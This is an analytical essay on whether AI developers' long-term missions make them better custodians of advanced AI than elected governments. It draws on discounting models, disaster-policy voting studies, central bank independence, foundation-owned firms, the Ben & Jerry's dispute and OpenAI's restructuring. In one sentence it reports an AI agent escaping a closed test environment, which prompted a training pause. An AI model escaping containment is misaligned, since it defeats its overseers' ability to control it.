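# Whether AI Developers' Long-Horizon Missions Make Them Better Custodians than Elected Governments

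## The claim that developers look further ahead, and how to test it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, say they work for humanity over the long run, and both have adopted unusual legal forms to hold themselves to that aim. Frontier developers largely decide how fast to build stronger systems, which ones to release and what precautions to take. A custodian of advanced AI is whoever makes those choices on behalf of others.

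The obvious alternative to developers as custodians is an elected government. Governments are often criticised for electoral short-termism, the tendency of elected officials to favour benefits that arrive before the next election over larger ones that arrive later. Since developers have long-term missions, people might conclude that they would be safer custodians. The comparison depends on time horizon, which is how far in the future a consequence can be and still change what a decision-maker does.

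### The argument and who makes it

Written out in full, the argument has four steps.

1. Elected governments neglect distant risks.
2. Some developers have bound themselves to long-term missions.
3. A longer time horizon leads to better decisions about AI.
4. Those developers are therefore better custodians than elected governments.

Few people defend the whole argument. The developers' own statements contain parts of it, mostly in a weaker form, but their chief executives publicly reject the conclusion that developers are better custodians than elected governments.

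AI developers are fairly mild in their criticism of governments. When Anthropic announced its governance structure, it wrote that laws and social norms had "yet to catch up with AI". That is a complaint about speed, and a far-sighted legislature can still be slow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to a charge of short-termism in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he called it deeply unclear whether humanity's "social, political, and technological systems" are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. But that doubt covers technologists as well, and neither remark is about elections. Support for the claim that elections make governments short-sighted has to come from outside the AI companies.

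Developers are much bolder about their own missions. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Writing as chair of OpenAI's board, Taylor (2025) claimed in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Anthropic expects its structure to produce better decisions "when the stakes are highest", for instance by rewarding leaders who check future models for catastrophic risks rather than rushing to be first to market. But Anthropic is comparing itself with an ordinary company whose directors answer to stockholders, which leaves open how its board would compare with a regulator or a parliament.

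The founding stories make the same kind of comparison. *An Open Letter*, an appeal by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, reproduces an email that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote before the company existed. Altman thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first, with some sort of nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Amodei (2026) gives Anthropic's version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is that a careful company could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without that company. Both claims could be true even if governments were the better custodians.

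The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic disagree with the conclusion that developers are better custodians than elected governments. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and should not be "just made by AI labs". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for shared international standards with the United States in the lead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, treats competition between companies as a guard against concentrated power, which would hardly be needed if one developer's mission were a sufficient guarantee. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and two months later outlined legislation that would bind Anthropic and its rivals.

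*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, and that he favours only rules that give Anthropic an advantage. This seems unfair to Amodei's stated position, since the essay Karpf criticises had already called on governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company. Karpf's criticism is stronger when applied to present conditions. Supervisors inside banks have authority because the government puts them there, and evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily lack that backing. Where there are few binding rules, developers are custodians by default, and their missions are a large part of why anyone might feel comfortable with that. The argument that these missions make developers better custodians than elected governments therefore deserves a test, even though hardly anyone defends it.

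### Public benefit corporations and mission bodies

In an ordinary American corporation, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, so directors have good reason to put stockholders' returns first. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance those returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter to show why a company might choose this form. He explains that Elon Musk bid so far above the advisers' valuation that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even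 if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern. The form protects directors who want to act on the mission, but it does little to make others act on it. Anthropic has conceded that PBC status allows directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public.

A mission body is meant to fill that gap. It is a trust or foundation that appoints directors to protect the company's stated purpose, and ordinary investors do not choose its members. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. OpenAI has the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the for-profit company's directors and also owns part of the company. Taylor put the stake at roughly $130 billion in October 2025 and pointed out that it gains value as the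 company succeeds, which means more money for philanthropy. But the stake also gives the Foundation a financial interest in growth that it may one day have to slow to protect the mission.

### Purpose, structure and conduct

Someone who calls a developer long-sighted may mean its stated purpose, a structure that protects that purpose, or its conduct. A company can be long-sighted in any one of these respects but not the others.

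A stated purpose is easy to adopt and fairly easy to change. Google put the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 share prospectus, where, as ABC News notes, it had no legal force. Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's wording across successive years in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that in 2024 the company cut several sentences down to one, which does not mention safety.

Structure is harder to change because it consists of rules about who appoints directors, who can remove them and who must approve changes to the rules. It gives people the power to insist on the purpose but does not guarantee that they will use it.

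Only a developer's conduct shows its time horizon in the sense defined above, and so far much of the evidence about that conduct comes from the companies. Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the sake of the mission. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The pause followed an AI agent's escape from a closed test environment. A company with a short horizon might also stop after such an incident, so this pause is weaker evidence of foresight than an unprompted one would be.

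In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the outside AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was playing down to investors its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would not slow down alone. The following month, Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking unilaterally, which counts somewhat against the second conclusion.

### How a race shortens the horizon

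Race pressure is the incentive to move faster because a rival may get there first. A small model is the easiest way to see how it affects time horizons.

Suppose that a precaution taken today brings a benefit B in T years. Two things reduce what the benefit is worth now to the actor who pays for the precaution. One is plain impatience, a rate r at which later benefits count for less. The other is the yearly chance h of losing power or market position before the benefit arrives. The chance of still being in place after T years is exp(−hT), impatience multiplies the benefit by exp(−rT), and together they give its value today:

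V = B·exp(−(r+h)T)

The rate h is continuous, so h = 0.5 means about a 39% chance of losing one's place within a year. In this example, B = 100, T = 10 and r = 0.02. All the numbers below are illustrative and describe no actual company or politician.

| Actor | h | Chance of still being in place after 10 years | Value today of a benefit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a secure position | 0.05 | 61% | about 50 |
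| Politician with even odds at an election every four years | 0.173 | 18% | 14.5 |
| Company in a close race | 0.25 | 8% | 6.7 |
| Company in a desperate race | 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.6 |

If the precaution costs 10 today, the secure company and the politician both pay for it. The company in a close race is just as patient, but it does not pay because it fears falling out of the race. That fear makes it act more short-sightedly than the politician, who faces voters every four years.

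We can only guess how large h is for real developers, but their own descriptions do not suggest that it is small. Amodei warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as having told investors that it would lose to rivals unless it managed to use AI to build better AI. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not get left behind. Positions also seem to shift quickly. In mid-September 2026 Karpf described Anthropic as winning the race, and in late October Mowshowitz wrote that it had struggled against OpenAI and others over the summer quarter. The same post puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so bankruptcy is not much of a worry, but h depends on a company's place at the frontier, which even a rich company can lose. The formula is also too favorable to racing companies because it holds h fixed, whereas a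 precaution that slows a company down raises h.

A mission is supposed to remove h from the calculation. An actor who cares about the result, and not who achieves it, loses nothing if a rival takes over and delivers the same benefit. The value today is then B·exp(−rT), or about 82, however intense the competition. OpenAI's charter states this idea almost word for word. It counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to achieve it, and it promises to help a safety-conscious project that gets close first. The same reasoning applies outside companies, so a legislator who cares more about whether a flood wall gets built than about who opens it has the same long horizon.

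There is a catch, which is that the rival has to deliver the same benefit. Let q be the share of the benefit that survives if a rival takes over. The value becomes

V = B·exp(−rT)·[exp(−hT) + q(1−exp(−hT))]

With h = 0.25, a developer that trusts its rivals completely (q = 1) still values the benefit at 82. This falls to 44 at q = 0.5, 14 at q = 0.1, and back to 6.7 at q = 0, the same as for a company that cares only about its own position. A developer convinced that everyone else would squander the benefit has strong reasons to spend on staying ahead, but weak reasons to spend on precautions that help only if it stays ahead.

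Both companies express low trust in rivals when they describe themselves. In an early email, Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first, and Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". OpenAI promised its help only to a "value-aligned" project and believed it had to be at the cutting edge to have any effect. Amodei likewise thinks Anthropic's example influences others more when the company is at the front, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Even if these beliefs are correct and sincerely held, they can bring back much of the short-sightedness that the mission was meant to remove.

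### Four questions for every case

A costly test is an occasion when an actor's stated mission and near-term interest call for different choices. Such occasions may be rare. Anthropic says public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions. If so, years of ordinary good behaviour reveal little about how far ahead a company looks, because a company that wanted only profit would have behaved in much the same way. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes if and when public benefit "becomes costly".

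Some apparent sacrifices are not evidence that a developer looks further ahead. Amodei describes how responsible practices win recruits, and sometimes customers, for the company that adopts them. A practice that soon benefits the company is welcome, but an impatient company would have reason to adopt it too.

Four questions apply to each case that follows, whether the actor is a company or a government.

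1. **What did the actor promise?** The wording matters, and so does anyone's power to enforce it. OpenAI declared in November 2026 that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. According to Constantin, the post does not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen if one did not.
2. **What did it do at a costly test?** An answer needs some measure of what the actor gave up, preferably from someone other than the actor.
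3. **Who could reverse the decision?** A precaution that a chief executive can cancel alone is weaker than one that needs the consent of people with different interests. The question also applies to mistakes, where it matters whether the people who bear the consequences can get a bad decision undone.
4. **How long did it last?** For a claim about long horizons this is the closest thing to a direct measurement, and the companies are young. Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that critics expect the listing to test the company's commitment to safety, and a few weeks of trading cannot show whether they are right.

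## Long-range decisions outside AI: elections, central banks and company owners

AI developers have been making costly choices for only a few years, but political scientists and economists have studied elected governments and ordinary companies for decades. Some of that work separates short-sightedness from problems that resemble it. The distinction matters because a trust or foundation can help with only some of these problems.

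### Why voters reward relief and ignore preparedness

The best-known evidence of electoral short-termism concerns floods, storms and earthquakes in the United States. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county-level data on disaster damage, federal spending and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, which pays for past harm such as ruined crops, and preparedness, which reduces future harm through projects such as flood control works. They then estimated how each affected the vote for the president's party, after allowing for each county's usual leanings and the national mood in each election.

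Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although it was by far the better investment. Each dollar spent on preparedness prevented an estimated $7.37 of damage in one four-year election cycle, and about $15 when later cycles were included, assuming a 4% interest rate and protection that wears out at 6% a year. These are averages, and the next project would probably do less good than the ones already built.

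Federal disaster spending was in line with how people voted. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For each dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness in the three years before the 1988 election, but only 5 cents in the three years before the 2004 election. Most of that 5 cents went to firefighting grants that had more to do with terrorism than with natural disasters.

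Politicians' inability to see past the next election explains this case poorly. Relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so voters were not simply forgetting what happened earlier. They also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. The benefits of preparedness arrive fairly soon. The politician in the earlier example, who has even odds of surviving an election every four years, would value $7.37 of prevented damage four years from now at about $3.40 today, so a dollar of preparedness would still be worth spending if voters gave credit for it.

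Voters seem not to give governments credit for preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters are myopic only in the sense that they are unwilling to pay for disasters that have not happened yet. Even this may be too strong, because when Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from collective relief such as debris removal, only the payments to individuals won votes. Just 0.4% of preparedness spending goes to individuals, so it is hard to tell whether voters dislike paying early or just like receiving money directly.

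Public attention to a danger also fades quickly. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Late that year, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairs to levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The second question was slightly stricter, but hardly enough to explain the drop. Information may affect support for preparedness more than experience does. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports on a study in which opposition to preparedness came from misconceptions about its advantages over relief rather than from a lack of personal experience of disasters.

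This precedent is discouraging for AI. A government that prevents an AI disaster has little to show voters, but a company that prevents one has the same problem with its customers and investors. The problem would remain even if everyone involved were perfectly patient.

### Impatience or distrust

Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tested directly whether citizens care less about distant benefits. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) describes the first wave of their experiment, in which 1,067 American adults read a short brief about Social Security, the public pension programme. According to the brief, the programme would run short of money, leading to large tax rises and benefit cuts, but a reform could prevent this through smaller tax rises and cuts now. The researchers randomly varied whether the crisis would come in 5, 10 or 40 years.

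On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the reform was about 0.10 lower when the crisis was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away. This is a moderate difference, about as large as the gap between people with and without a college degree. It came mainly from respondents who had little trust in the government to use money wisely, who were much less willing to pay for the distant benefit. Respondents who did trust the government supported the reform about equally whatever the date.

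The published article, Jacobs and Matthews (2012), *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, drew on a second wave of interviews and reached the same conclusion. Citizens doubted that the policy would work over so long a period and that later politicians would stick to it, but they showed little sign of impatience. In a plain-language account, Jacobs and Matthews (2013), *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, they add that timing had less effect when they told people that the reform was a simple matter of bookkeeping.

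The researchers could randomly assign dates but not trust, and trusting people may differ from others in ways the survey missed. In the first wave, reassurances from experts barely changed how likely respondents thought the reform was to work. Half of those told that the crisis was 40 years away still expected it within about 20. Later survey experiments have also found fairly patient citizens, but have not always found that trust plays a role. The finding that voters are less impatient than politicians assume therefore looks firmer than the explanation based on trust.

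If distrust is a large part of the problem, institutions can help by making promises harder to break. In follow-up studies, the same researchers found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment when the money would go into a trust fund with a legally fixed purpose. They were also more willing to pay higher fuel taxes when their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the projects. Jacobs said taxpayers want "ironclad assurances" that officials will spend the money as promised. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) developed this into a general theory that support for public investment depends on whether institutions make the promised benefits believable.

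*Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* (Jacobs, 2016) stresses that democratic governments vary substantially in their willingness to invest in long-term social goods. Elections alone cannot explain this variation, because every democracy holds them.

### Central banks and the power to take independence back

The independent central bank is the most studied attempt to make a long-range political promise believable. The theory comes from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) and from Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983), and it applies even if politicians are not short-sighted. Businesses and workers agree on prices and wages expecting a certain rate of inflation. If inflation turns out higher, real wages fall, companies hire more people and the economy gets a temporary lift. A government is therefore always tempted to create more inflation than people expect.

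A standard simplified version of the model makes the trap clear. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expect, *a* the harm that inflation does and *b* the gain from a surprise. The government tries to minimise the loss

L = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Once people have formed their expectations, the government does best by choosing π = b/a. But people can work this out too, so they expect b/a from the start, and the country gets the inflation without the lift that a surprise would bring. With a = 1 and b = 4, inflation is 4% and the loss is 8. Zero inflation would cut the loss to 0, but people would not believe a promise of it, because the government would gain by breaking it.

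Kenneth Rogoff (1985) showed that a government could do better by handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If the banker acts as though *a* were 2, inflation falls to 2% and the country's loss, still calculated with *a* = 1, falls from 8 to 2. This works even if the banker is no wiser or more public-spirited than the politicians, as long as the banker has different priorities and the politicians cannot easily interfere.

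Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) looked for this effect in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*. They scored 16 rich countries on central bank independence by averaging two earlier indices, then compared the scores with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the highest score, 4, and average inflation of about 3%. New Zealand scored 1 and averaged 7.6% inflation, while Spain scored 1.5 and averaged 8.5%. On average, countries with independent central banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

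The pattern is impressive, but it comes from only sixteen countries, and central bank independence was not randomly assigned among them. Adam Posen (1993) argued that a strong financial sector opposed to inflation could produce both an independent central bank and low inflation. If so, copying the law without the political support would achieve little. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that, in a larger group of countries, independence explained little of the variation in inflation once they controlled for other differences, such as openness to trade. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies and found that journals had favoured positive results, though a real effect remained after they corrected for this. Independence probably lowers inflation, but by less than the original comparison suggests and more reliably where politicians respect it.

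The origin of these banks matters as much as their results for the comparison with AI developers. Elected legislatures created most of the independent central banks in modern democracies. Congress set up the Federal Reserve in 1913 and can change its powers by law. The British Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1998 and let the Treasury temporarily take it back in extreme economic circumstances. New Zealand's 1989 law required a published inflation target and allowed the government to dismiss a governor who performed badly against it. The European Central Bank is harder to change because its independence rests on a treaty, but elected governments negotiated that treaty and their parliaments or voters approved it.

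The power to revoke a central bank's independence can do harm, because politicians may use it just when that independence is needed. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. The bank then cut interest rates while prices were rising, and official inflation passed 80% in 2022. But the same power lets the public correct a central bank that pursues its target badly or pursues the wrong one.

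Central banks are therefore an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to leave AI to developers because governments are short-sighted. They show that elected governments can recognise a weakness of their own and delegate a task to people who do not share it. Governments gave them a fairly narrow goal, and statistics show every month how well they are doing. No legislature chose the trustees of an AI company or set their goal, and "the benefit of humanity" has no monthly statistic. (Whether such a grant of authority is legitimate even when a legislature makes it is a separate question, which comes up later.)

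### Managers and the stock market

Quarterly earnings reports can put short-term pressure on managers of listed companies, much as elections do on politicians. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up some long-term value to keep earnings smooth. Most of these would accept only a small sacrifice, but about a quarter of the whole sample would accept a moderate one. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value.

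People rarely admit to damaging their own company, so these answers deserve some weight. They don't measure how much damage managers actually do, since a small sacrifice in a hypothetical case might mean very little. They also provide no comparison between listed companies and others.

John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) made that comparison in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*. They matched listed American companies with unlisted ones of similar size in the same industry, assuming that owners who run a closely held company feel less pressure from quarterly results. The unlisted companies invested about 6.8% of total assets a year and the listed ones about 3.7%. Unlisted companies also responded more strongly when investment opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as one would expect if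 the stock market were the cause.

Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite result using American corporate tax returns, which cover a much more representative set of unlisted companies. After making the two groups comparable, they found that listed companies invested more, particularly in research and development. Companies also shifted their investment towards research after they listed. This may be because shareholders can spread the risk of a failed project more easily than a family or a bank can. The result may depend on which unlisted companies are in the data, so neither finding is strong evidence on its own.

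Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that stock-market short-termism does much harm to the economy. In *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2018), he argued that serious harm should have reduced research spending, but that spending had risen. Investment in equipment should have weakened more in the United States than in countries where stock markets matter less, but it had weakened in those countries too. Share buybacks should have drained companies of cash, but many large companies held plenty of it. Investors had also paid high prices for companies such as Amazon, whose large profits lay far in the future.

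Roe also points out that a short-sighted decision by one company need not hurt the economy, because another company or a venture capital fund can take the opportunity it neglected. This argument is persuasive for profitable projects but does not apply to precautions. If one AI developer neglects a safety measure because it costs too much, no rival makes money by carrying it out on that developer's behalf.

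So the evidence doesn't support a general claim that either companies or governments look further ahead. Shareholders will often wait a long time for a profit, but we can't infer from this how a company will handle distant harm to people who own none of its shares.

### Foundations as patient owners

In Denmark, foundations control many large companies, including Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. These foundations have no owners, and their company shares usually come from a founder who wanted to keep the company together. Their power over the company's board resembles that of a mission body.

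In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Steen Thomsen and colleagues (2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies. The foundations kept their shares longer than other owners. Their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less, survived longer and scored higher on a combined index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

In the earlier model, a controlling foundation lowers *h*, the yearly chance that the decision-maker loses its place, because outsiders cannot buy the company without the foundation's consent and angry shareholders cannot replace the board. The Danish results suggest that this security lengthens time horizons. Part of the effect may be selection, since founders are more likely to give a foundation a company that is already stable and successful. But a foundation does not protect the company against a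 rival with a better product, which is the main danger for AI developers.

Details of the structure seem to matter too. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) studied "managerial distance", or how far a foundation stays out of running its company, for instance by having different people on the two boards. Companies with more distance tended to perform better, possibly because it is easier to judge managers from outside than to judge oneself.

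### The dispute at Ben & Jerry's

Owners who are willing to wait for profits may not be willing to give them up. To find out what happens when a mission body wants a company to lose money for a cause, Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, looked for companies that have both investors who want a return and what they call self-appointed mission guardians, who can override those investors for a purpose sharply at odds with profit. They found only three: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's.

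Ben & Jerry's was known for supporting progressive causes when the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual 11-seat board. It filled two seats, and the other nine went to independent directors who chose their own colleagues and successors. These directors had primary responsibility for the company's "social mission" and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations. Unilever and the independent directors later came into dispute.

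1. **2000 to 2020.** The two sides kept their disagreements private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. According to the board, its objections in 2008 persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.
2. **July 2021.** Under its chair, Anuradha Mittal, the board decided that selling ice cream in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders was inconsistent with the company's values. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, against the board's wishes, added that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned that sentence.
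3. **July 2021 to early 2022.** American politicians condemned the decision and at least six states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The licensee, Avi Zinger, sued both companies.
4. **June 2022.** Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he wishes, under its Hebrew and Arabic names.
5. **July 2022 to 2024.** The independent directors sued Unilever over the transfer. A settlement that December included $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, which Mittal would choose subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. The two sides could not agree on the groups, and the board sued again in November 2024.
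6. **2025 to early 2026.** Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum changed the bylaws of Ben & Jerry's to impose a nine-year term limit that also counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors then asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

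Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because, in their judgement, the directors harmed the investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. A licensee who had been about to lose his contract ended up with permanent rights. Even a supporter of the directors' cause would find it hard to deny that they set it back.

It is less clear how much investors lost because of the affair. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also published disappointing results in the same week, and the headline of the news report behind the $10 billion figure blamed rising commodity prices. The chief executive's departure, which Fried and Reiter also mention, followed a failed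 attempt at a large acquisition. The boycott surely did some harm, but these figures cannot show how much. Fried discloses that he has worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes that he and Reiter discuss.

The case is more useful as evidence about how mission bodies work. The promise listed 11 priorities, such as sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in dairy cows. Fried and Reiter argue that a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside that historical mission, which the company's own charter described as nonpartisan. The directors thought it fell within their duties. No neutral party had the job of deciding this quickly, so each side acted on its own reading. Over the decades a board can last, its idea of the mission can change.

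The directors also had less power than it seemed. They could announce a boycott, but the parent company controlled the chief executive, the money and the assets it handed to Zinger. A new parent later removed the directors by rewriting the bylaws. If the courts accept that step, the arrangement was always less secure than both sides had assumed for 25 years.

### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk avoid the problem

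Mission bodies have long controlled two much larger companies without anything similar happening. A charitable trust holds roughly 80% of the votes in The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, and uses its income to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of Novo Nordisk's directors. Supporters of OpenAI's or Anthropic's structure could reasonably cite both as successes.

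Fried and Reiter think that the comparison fails because these missions depend on profit. The Hershey trustees' duty is to keep money flowing to the school, so they would breach it by appointing directors who sacrificed profit for some other cause. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four aims. One is to give the company a stable basis, which it achieves just by keeping control. The other three all need dividends far into the future, because they are to support medical research, diabetes hospitals in Denmark, and wider scientific and humanitarian work. In both cases, what is good for the mission is usually good for the other shareholders.

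In 2002 the Hershey trustees planned to sell the company so that the school their trust funds would not depend on chocolate alone for its wealth. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them, arguing that a sale would hurt the local community, and the trustees gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth. The episode can be read as an elected official sacrificing a school's long-term interest to win votes, or as the only point at which the people of the town had any say. Either way, a state official had considerable power over a supposedly independent trust, and state officials oversee OpenAI's foundation too.

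The good record of foundation-owned companies is therefore weak evidence of how a mission body will act when its mission costs money. Hershey's trust can be patient for a century without choosing between its school and its shareholders. An AI developer's mission body may have to delay a profitable model because the model could harm people who are neither customers nor owners of the company. Ben & Jerry's is the closest older precedent, though its stakes were far lower.

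Most critics expect mission bodies to do too little in that position. Trustees face pressure from investors and larger partners, whose money and help the company needs, from influential founders, and from employees who hold shares and want them to rise. Nobody can design a bonus that rewards trustees for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that benefit well enough. Fried and Reiter accept this danger but add that people who answer to nobody may also do too much, and damage both the mission and the company. They count the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 as an example.

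Two failures among three companies are not enough to estimate how often such structures fail, and the paper does not claim otherwise. The structure at Ben & Jerry's also worked tolerably for two decades before it broke down. The more useful part of the argument is that protecting guardians from investors helps them insist on the mission but also makes them harder to stop when they are wrong. Anthropic allows a large enough majority of its stockholders to override its trust, which reduces the danger that the trust will do too much and increases the danger that it will do too little.

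Central banks face the same trade-off, but a legislature can overrule them on behalf of the whole public. At Anthropic, investors can overrule the trust, which exists to resist their interests. Even a mission body that handles this trade-off perfectly governs only one company. Fried and Reiter expect that if one developer gives up a profitable but dangerous project, developers without guardians will rush to take it over. A legislature can ban the project for every company in its jurisdiction.

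## OpenAI from its 2018 charter to the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI has kept roughly the same mission since 2015 but has changed its legal form twice, both times because it needed more money than it could raise under the old one. Each change somewhat weakened the protections for the mission, and the second would have weakened them much more if two state officials had not intervened.

### From donations to capped profits

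Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. They announced $1 billion in pledges and wanted to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors eventually gave about $130 million, while the cost of research rose sharply. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, reports that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

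In March 2019 the nonprofit's board set up a for-profit company under its own control and limited what investors and staff could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to offer later ones a lower multiple. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. If one of the first investors put in $10 million and their share of the profits came to $5 billion, they would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

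OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its cap on investors' returns, set at 100 times the original investment, had a safety purpose. Capped investors have less reason to push for a release that might be catastrophically dangerous. Suppose a company can choose between a careful release, which will certainly return 80 times the investment, and a reckless one, which has an even chance of returning 200 times or nothing. Without the cap, the reckless release returns 100 times on average, so investors who care only about money prefer it. With the cap, it returns them only 50 times on average, so they prefer the careful one. The cap changes nothing when all the possible returns are below it, so these investors would still choose an even chance of 15 times or nothing over a certain 5 times.

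The cap would therefore have affected decisions only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which is also when its systems would probably be most dangerous. By then, the cap might have been too high to have any effect. The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them in less than four years.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its charter in 2018, a year before it created its capped-profit company. The charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the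 details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned and safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. This directly addresses race pressure, and few companies have promised anything like it. But the wording leaves every judgement to OpenAI, including whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to AGI.

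In April 2026 Altman published five new principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They omit the charter's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, found the charter still on the company's website in September, with that promise unchanged. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had also made the charter part of the terms on which they allowed the restructuring. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, therefore went too far in reporting that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

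The promise still stands, but it is hard to find any sign that it affects what OpenAI does. The company's June public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) presents the five principles as the guide to how it builds AI. In one of them, OpenAI anticipates periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This might be more useful than the old promise if several companies reach the front together, but it does not specify what would trigger this cooperation or commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

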